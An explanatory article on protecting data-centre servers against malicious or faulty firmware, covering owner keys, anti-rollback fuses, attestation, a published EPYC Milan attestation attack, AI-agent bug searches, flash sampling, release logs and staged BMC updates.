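An operator can't do much about the chance that a firmware signer fails. It can set up its servers so that a valid vendor signature isn't enough to install firmware, and so that bad firmware is harder to hide. NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193, set three goals, which CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification summarises as protection, detection and recovery. Protection keeps bad firmware out, detection finds it, and recovery restores good firmware. No single measure achieves all three:

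| Measure | Could have stopped or revealed | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner key required as well as the vendor's | Firmware that a thief signed with MSI's leaked keys | A malicious release that the operator also signs |
| Minimum version in fuses | Old Supermicro images with known flaws | A flaw in the current version, as in EDK II |
| Attestation | Firmware that the vendor never published | A malicious official release |
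| Reading the flash chip | MoonBounce and other altered UEFI firmware | Code that exists only in memory |
| Public log of releases | The ASUS files, if someone signed them outside the release process | Malicious code added during the build, as in the infected games |
| Store of approved images | Gigabyte's unattended downloads | An intruder who sends firmware straight to a BMC |
| Staged installation | A faulty update | Malware that acts only on chosen machines, as at ASUS |

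### Owner keys

An owner key is a signing key that the operator holds. The device requires firmware to be signed with this key as well as the vendor's. One design that supports owner keys is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established in 2022. Chip makers build it into the processor, GPU or network chip that it protects. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, maintains the design.

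When such a chip starts, its boot ROM checks Caliptra's own firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification gives the main steps:

1. The ROM hashes the list of vendor keys that came with the firmware and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. It hashes the owner's public key and compares the result with the owner's hash held on the device.
3. It checks the revocation fuses to make sure the vendor key in use is still valid.
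4. It verifies the vendor's signature and then the owner's, both over the same header. The header leads through a chain of hashes to every piece of code.

The device accepts an image *m* only if both of these succeed:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{\text{vendor}}, H(m), s_{\text{vendor}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk_{\text{owner}}, H(m), s_{\text{owner}})$$

Each party signs with both an ordinary algorithm and one designed to resist quantum computers, so the firmware needs four valid signatures.

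A gang with a stolen vendor key still couldn't produce the owner's signatures. The vendor could also recover more easily than MSI, because the fused hash covers a list of up to four ordinary keys and the chip can revoke each one by burning a fuse. This helps only if the vendor stores the keys separately, since a thief who took all of them would leave the vendor in much the same position as MSI.

The owner key also protects less if the operator signs updates without checking them. If an automated system signs everything the vendor sends, the key still blocks a thief who sends forged firmware directly to a device, but not a malicious official release.

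The operator also has to get its key onto the device. Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, propose a method for the Open Compute Project, which develops shared designs for data-centre hardware. A new device accepts the first owner key that anyone installs, without the vendor's permission. The owner can then choose one of three modes:

- In volatile mode, the device forgets the owner key when it loses power, and something else in the server has to supply it again.
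- In locked mode, the device keeps the key. Changing it requires a signature from a second key that the owner also holds.
- In disabled mode, the owner installs only the second key. The device continues to rely on the vendor's keys, but an attacker can't install an owner key.

Without an owner key, the device falls back to the vendor's keys. An attacker who kept a volatile owner key from reaching the device would remove the extra protection, so the operator should confirm through attestation that the key is present before assigning the machine any work.

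Hillier and Zhang also let the vendor use its own signing key to remove an owner's keys during repairs. Anyone who stole that key could do the same on a machine they could reach. Vendors may let owners turn this override off, but an owner who then lost the unlocking key could end up with a device that nobody can repair.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a separate root-of-trust chip. According to Open Secura, which hosts OpenTitan documentation, the chip maker's keys verify the first updatable stage, which the owner can't change. That stage verifies the next one with the owner's keys. A thief with the chip maker's key could therefore sign a version of the first stage that skips the owner's check. This wouldn't work on Caliptra, because its ROM checks both parties' signatures itself.

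OpenTitan also handles a change of owner more strictly than Hillier and Zhang do. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the previous owner, or occasionally the chip maker, has to sign the new owner's keys.

Few operators can use these designs yet. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* reported that Google expected to have OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026. Google, which develops both AI models and server hardware, already uses its own Titan chips to verify a machine's firmware at start-up and during updates, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* also lists Caliptra and OpenTitan among the projects it uses. Operators who buy finished servers have to ask which parts accept an owner key. On current machines, their closest options are often installing their own keys in Secure Boot and on BlueField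 cards.

### Minimum versions

An owner key doesn't prevent rollback, because the operator's signature on last year's firmware is still valid. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* addresses this by having the device store in fuses the lowest security version it will accept. This minimum can be lower than the security version of the running firmware, so an operator running version 10 with a minimum of 7 could still return to version 7, 8 or 9 if version 10 caused trouble. Once version 10 has proved reliable, a later release can raise the minimum.

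Each increase in the minimum burns another fuse, so with 32 bits the minimum can't go above 32. Only the ROM can burn these fuses. It does so before any updatable code runs, and only if a signed image specifies the increase.

The minimum firmware version can't be lowered once it has been raised. If version 12 raises the minimum to 12 and turns out to be faulty, the operator can't go back to version 11 and has to wait for a new release. Vendors may therefore be slow to raise the minimum, which gives attackers more time to exploit old flaws.

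Hillier and Zhang's specification calls for the minimum to return to the vendor's baseline when a device is sold, whereas the CHIPS Alliance specification has the new owner inherit it. Burnt fuses can't be reset, so Hillier and Zhang's rule could work only for a minimum stored elsewhere. Buyers of used accelerators should check whether the minimum resets or carries over.

### Attestation against reference measurements

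Gu and colleagues traced how a customer's virtual machine checks an H100 GPU. They describe these steps:

1. The verifier collects five certificates that link the GPU's reporting key to NVIDIA. It replaces the top one with its own trusted copy and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
2. It requests a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration.
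3. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching reference files from NVIDIA.
4. It compares the hashes.

The reference files come from NVIDIA, so a match can't rule out malware in an official release. An old release with a known flaw might also match, because the verifier chooses the reference file by the version in the report.

Operators can also check firmware against their own records. They can accept only the versions they have approved, save the measurements from a test machine, and compare every other machine's measurements with those. If one server in a thousand reports a different hash for the same version, the operator should investigate, even if NVIDIA's reference file allows both values.

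Caliptra also measures the owner's key and whether rollback protection is off. An operator could use these measurements to detect that someone had replaced its key. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two certificates, one for the chip maker's hardware and early firmware and one for the owner's part. The owner manages the key behind the second certificate, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the chip maker for everything.

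### The EPYC Milan attack

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that a server could provide valid proof of running updated firmware when it wasn't. They attacked AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential computing technology.

A customer's virtual machine on such a server can ask for an attestation report. The processor signs the report with a key that depends on the firmware version, so old firmware shouldn't be able to pass as new. The key comes from a secret seed in the chip's fuses. Simplified to one piece of firmware, the scheme is

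$$k_{255} = \text{seed}, \qquad k_{v-1} = H(k_v),$$

and firmware with version *v* receives $k_v$. It can hash that value to get the keys for older versions, but it can't reverse the hash to get the keys for newer ones. Anyone with the seed can calculate them all.

The researchers first had to run their own code on the security processor inside the chip. They used a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021, in which the signature covers the encrypted firmware but doesn't guarantee what it decrypts to. AMD can't change the ROM, and Milan has no minimum version for this part of the firmware, so an attacker can always reinstall an old, signed release. AMD had responded by giving newer firmware a higher version number, so that someone who exploited the flaw would get only an old key.

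That defence depended on keeping the seed secret. Shen and Qin found that the processor stopped later firmware from reading the seed's fuses but not from writing to them. They found two ways to recover the seed by writing to the fuses, and could then forge reports for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released.

The attack needs no physical access, but the attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its flash chip, for example through the BMC. A dishonest cloud company could do both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from such a company. A customer who rents a Milan server therefore can't rely on a valid attestation report alone. An operator who owns the server should worry about past intruders, because a seed they copied remains usable after the firmware is reinstalled.

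A forged processor report also weakens GPU attestation. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. If an attacker controls that virtual machine, an accurate report from the GPU doesn't protect the customer's data.

AMD told the researchers that the second attack needed no action because it depended on the first, which used an already disclosed flaw. It does depend on the first, but that does little to protect Milan processors, because nobody can remove the first flaw from them. The researchers don't claim that the whole attack works on later generations, which also check a hash of the decrypted firmware.

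For owners who don't use SEV-SNP, the risk is that someone could install altered firmware on a server before delivery and the server would still start normally. AMD recommends securing the flash chip, and Shen and Qin say owners can do this by rewriting it with an official image.

### Using AI agents to find flaws in roots of trust

Owner keys, minimum versions and attestation all depend on the root of trust working correctly. In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues published Mjolnir, the system of AI agents they used to search for flaws in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT.

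An ordinary search can miss these flaws because they may not crash anything. For example, Caliptra's firmware once accepted some privileged commands without checking who had sent them. Deliberate defences can also look like mistakes. OpenTitan checks some values twice so that an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage can't skip the check, and an agent unfamiliar with the design might report the second check as redundant.

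Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a document that describes the threats to each project in at most 90 lines. One agent studies the project and answers the other agents' questions. Others each examine one source file and report possible flaws, and another merges duplicate reports. A sceptical reviewer then rejects reports that the code doesn't support. For each remaining report, an agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw without changing the production code, and the reviewer examines the test.

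The team ran Mjolnir on six sets of code with 72,200 lines in total. It also compared the system with simpler single agents on Caliptra:

| Measure | Mjolnir | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings judged correct, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Known bugs found, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 34 | 7 of 34 |
| Known bugs found, using Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 34 | 12 of 34 |
| Average cost of a run, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | $180.03 | $3.50 |

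The first and last rows cover Caliptra's runtime firmware. The perfect score in the first row is less certain than it looks, because the maintainers often disagreed about what counted as a security bug. When more than one person judged a finding, pairs of reviewers agreed only 51% of the time. The team settled the disputes by rechecking the code. Mjolnir still scores 18 out of 18 without the disputed findings.

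The bugs Mjolnir misses matter more to an operator. Its best run found only half of the known bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, its reviewer agent wrongly dismissed 8 of the 18 known bugs that other agents had found. Over five runs, Mjolnir reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of them in only one run. A single clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a root of trust is sound.

Scans are most useful before manufacture, while the ROM can still be changed. Three root-of-trust projects already use Mjolnir to check proposed changes and scanned more than 800 of them in four months. Attackers can run similar searches on open code, but customers can also afford to at these prices. An operator can't search the source code of NVIDIA's GPU firmware, which is closed, but it can ask NVIDIA whether anyone has searched the boot ROM this way and how many times.

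### Reading the flash chip

A compromised device can misreport its own firmware, so it helps to read the flash chip with separate equipment and compare its contents with the approved image, leaving out areas that normally change, such as settings. This should reveal altered UEFI firmware even if an attacker signed it with a leaked Boot Guard key.

Reading a chip by hand takes time, so most operators would check only a sample. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 servers out of 1,000 and the operator reads 50 chips at random. The chance of finding at least one altered server is

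$$1 - \frac{\binom{990}{50}}{\binom{1000}{50}} \approx 40\%.$$

A 90% chance of finding at least one altered server requires about 205 readings. If the attacker altered only one server, 50 readings would have a 5% chance of finding it. It makes sense to concentrate the readings on machines that outsiders have handled, such as new deliveries and servers back from repair.

Reading the chip through the BMC is quicker, but a compromised BMC could return a clean copy. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat the checks of a separate root-of-trust chip by placing a device on its connection to the flash memory. This is one reason Caliptra is built into the chip it protects. An operator may have no way to read firmware stored inside a drive or GPU.

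### Public logs and a store of approved images

A vendor can record the hash of every firmware release in a public log, which anyone can read and the vendor can add to but not rewrite. Customers then refuse any image that isn't in the log, even if its signature is valid. Website certificates already have logs like this, and MrBruh used them to look for attacks on ASUS DriverHub.

The log can arrange its entries in a tree, in which each pair of hashes is hashed together until one value remains at the top. Checking that an image is included takes only one hash per level of the tree. For a million releases, that is

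$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384.

If ASUS updates had been logged, customers who checked the log would have refused the ShadowHammer attackers' file unless it was listed. If the attackers had added it, ASUS could have noticed a release it hadn't made, provided someone at the company was watching the log. A log would also expose a special version made for one customer. The log's operator might try to hide such an entry by showing customers different lists, so customers need to compare the log's top value with each other.

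The log wouldn't help if malicious code had entered the official build, as probably happened with the infected games, but it would preserve evidence of which release was affected.

An operator can keep its own store of approved firmware images, though it can't create a public log on a vendor's behalf. It downloads each release once, checks it, records its hash, and lets servers install firmware only from the store. Every server then gets the same file, even if the one on the vendor's website later changes. The store also provides an approved image for recovery and for comparison with the contents of the flash chips.

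An intruder who controlled the store could try to send one bad image to every server. The operator can reduce this risk by signing the list of approved hashes with a key kept offline. If the devices also require the owner key, the intruder can't install an image just by altering the store.

### An urgent BMC update for 1,000 servers

Suppose a vendor announces that attackers can take over its BMCs without a password and offers a signed fix. An operator with 1,000 identical servers wants to install it quickly but can't be sure the fix itself is safe. One possible timetable, with invented dates and group sizes, is:

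| Day | Step | Evidence that would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirm the release | The hash differs from the published one, or the vendor's security team doesn't recognise the file |
| 0 | Inspect the image | It has a test key, or changes that the stated fix doesn't explain |
| 1 | Install on two spare servers | The flash contents differ from the image, or the BMC tries to contact an unknown address |
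| 2 | Install on 10 servers | Servers fail to restart, or their measurements differ from the spare servers' |
| 4 | Install on 90 more | A fault appears on some versions of the hardware |
| 6 | Install on 400 more | Any new mismatch or unexplained traffic |
| 7 | Install on the last 500 | The same |

On day 0, the operator should call the vendor on a phone number it already has, because an attacker who can replace the firmware file may also control the announcement. Inspecting the firmware may reveal little if the vendor encrypts it. If the BMC supports an owner key, the operator signs the image for general use after testing it on the spare servers. The operator raises the minimum firmware version only after day 7, because raising it earlier would prevent a rollback.

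Malware that activates only on a particular server, as ShadowHammer did on chosen computers, could pass all of these checks. The operator can limit the damage by blocking outgoing connections from the BMC network, since few BMCs need them.

The timetable leaves servers without the fix for a combined total of

$$10 \times 2 + 90 \times 4 + 400 \times 6 + 500 \times 7 = 6{,}280$$

server-days, or about six days each. An attacker who needs only one vulnerable BMC has the full seven days.

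To decide whether the wait is worthwhile, let *p* be the chance that the update is malicious or seriously faulty, *q* the share of such updates that the checks would catch, and *h* the daily chance of an attack through the unfixed flaw. If either failure would do equal harm, waiting *d* days makes sense when

$$p \times q > h \times d.$$

Suppose, as a guess, that *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 50%. A seven-day wait is worthwhile only if the daily chance of attack is below about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. If attackers are already using the flaw and can reach the BMCs, the risk is almost certainly higher, and the operator should update sooner.

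The later pauses are the best steps to cut, because they mainly catch rare faults. Confirming the hash and testing two servers takes about a day and should catch a replaced file or a badly broken update. Better still, the operator can lower *h* by isolating the BMCs or turning off the vulnerable function as soon as the announcement arrives, which makes a careful installation much less risky.

### What an outside tester can establish

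An outside tester examining an AI developer's security can check much of this directly, starting with an inventory of keys. For each component, the tester asks who signs its firmware, which public keys it trusts, whether it accepts an owner key, and how someone would revoke each key. The tester can then check the answers against a few real machines and search their firmware for test keys and keys known to have leaked. If the developer can't name the signer for a power supply or a logic chip, the tester can report that as a finding.

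The tester can also ask for a revocation drill. The developer picks a boot file or key, pretends it has been compromised, and measures how long it takes for every machine to reject it. The drill should include spare servers in storage, since they will return to service with outdated revocation lists.

A third exercise uses an isolated test rack and images that the devices ought to refuse:

- a genuine image with a small change
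- an old, signed image with a known flaw
- a genuine image for a different model
- a genuine new release that the developer hasn't approved

If the last one installs, the vendor's signature alone is enough to install firmware, regardless of the developer's policy. The tester should also check whether anyone notices the failed attempts. Passing the first test proves fairly little, because Supermicro's faulty BMCs would have rejected a simple change to the signed code but accepted Ivanov's carefully rearranged files.

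Only the vendor can show an operator where it keeps its private keys, who can use them, what it has signed, and how it builds its firmware. It can't prove that nobody has ever copied a key, but it can offer good evidence, such as records showing that it created the key inside a hardware security module.

Vendors can let outsiders examine the hardware too. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes laboratory tests of the finished chip, done with Google and lowRISC. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra, partly to ensure that nobody could omit measurements without being noticed.

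Open code makes some of the vendor's claims easier to test. Caliptra's firmware images include an identifier for the exact source code used for each build, so an outsider could try to rebuild the firmware and compare the result with the vendor's image. For closed firmware, a vendor could give a tester its complete signing records to compare with the list of published releases. A signature without a matching release might come from an internal test build or be the first sign of a break-in.
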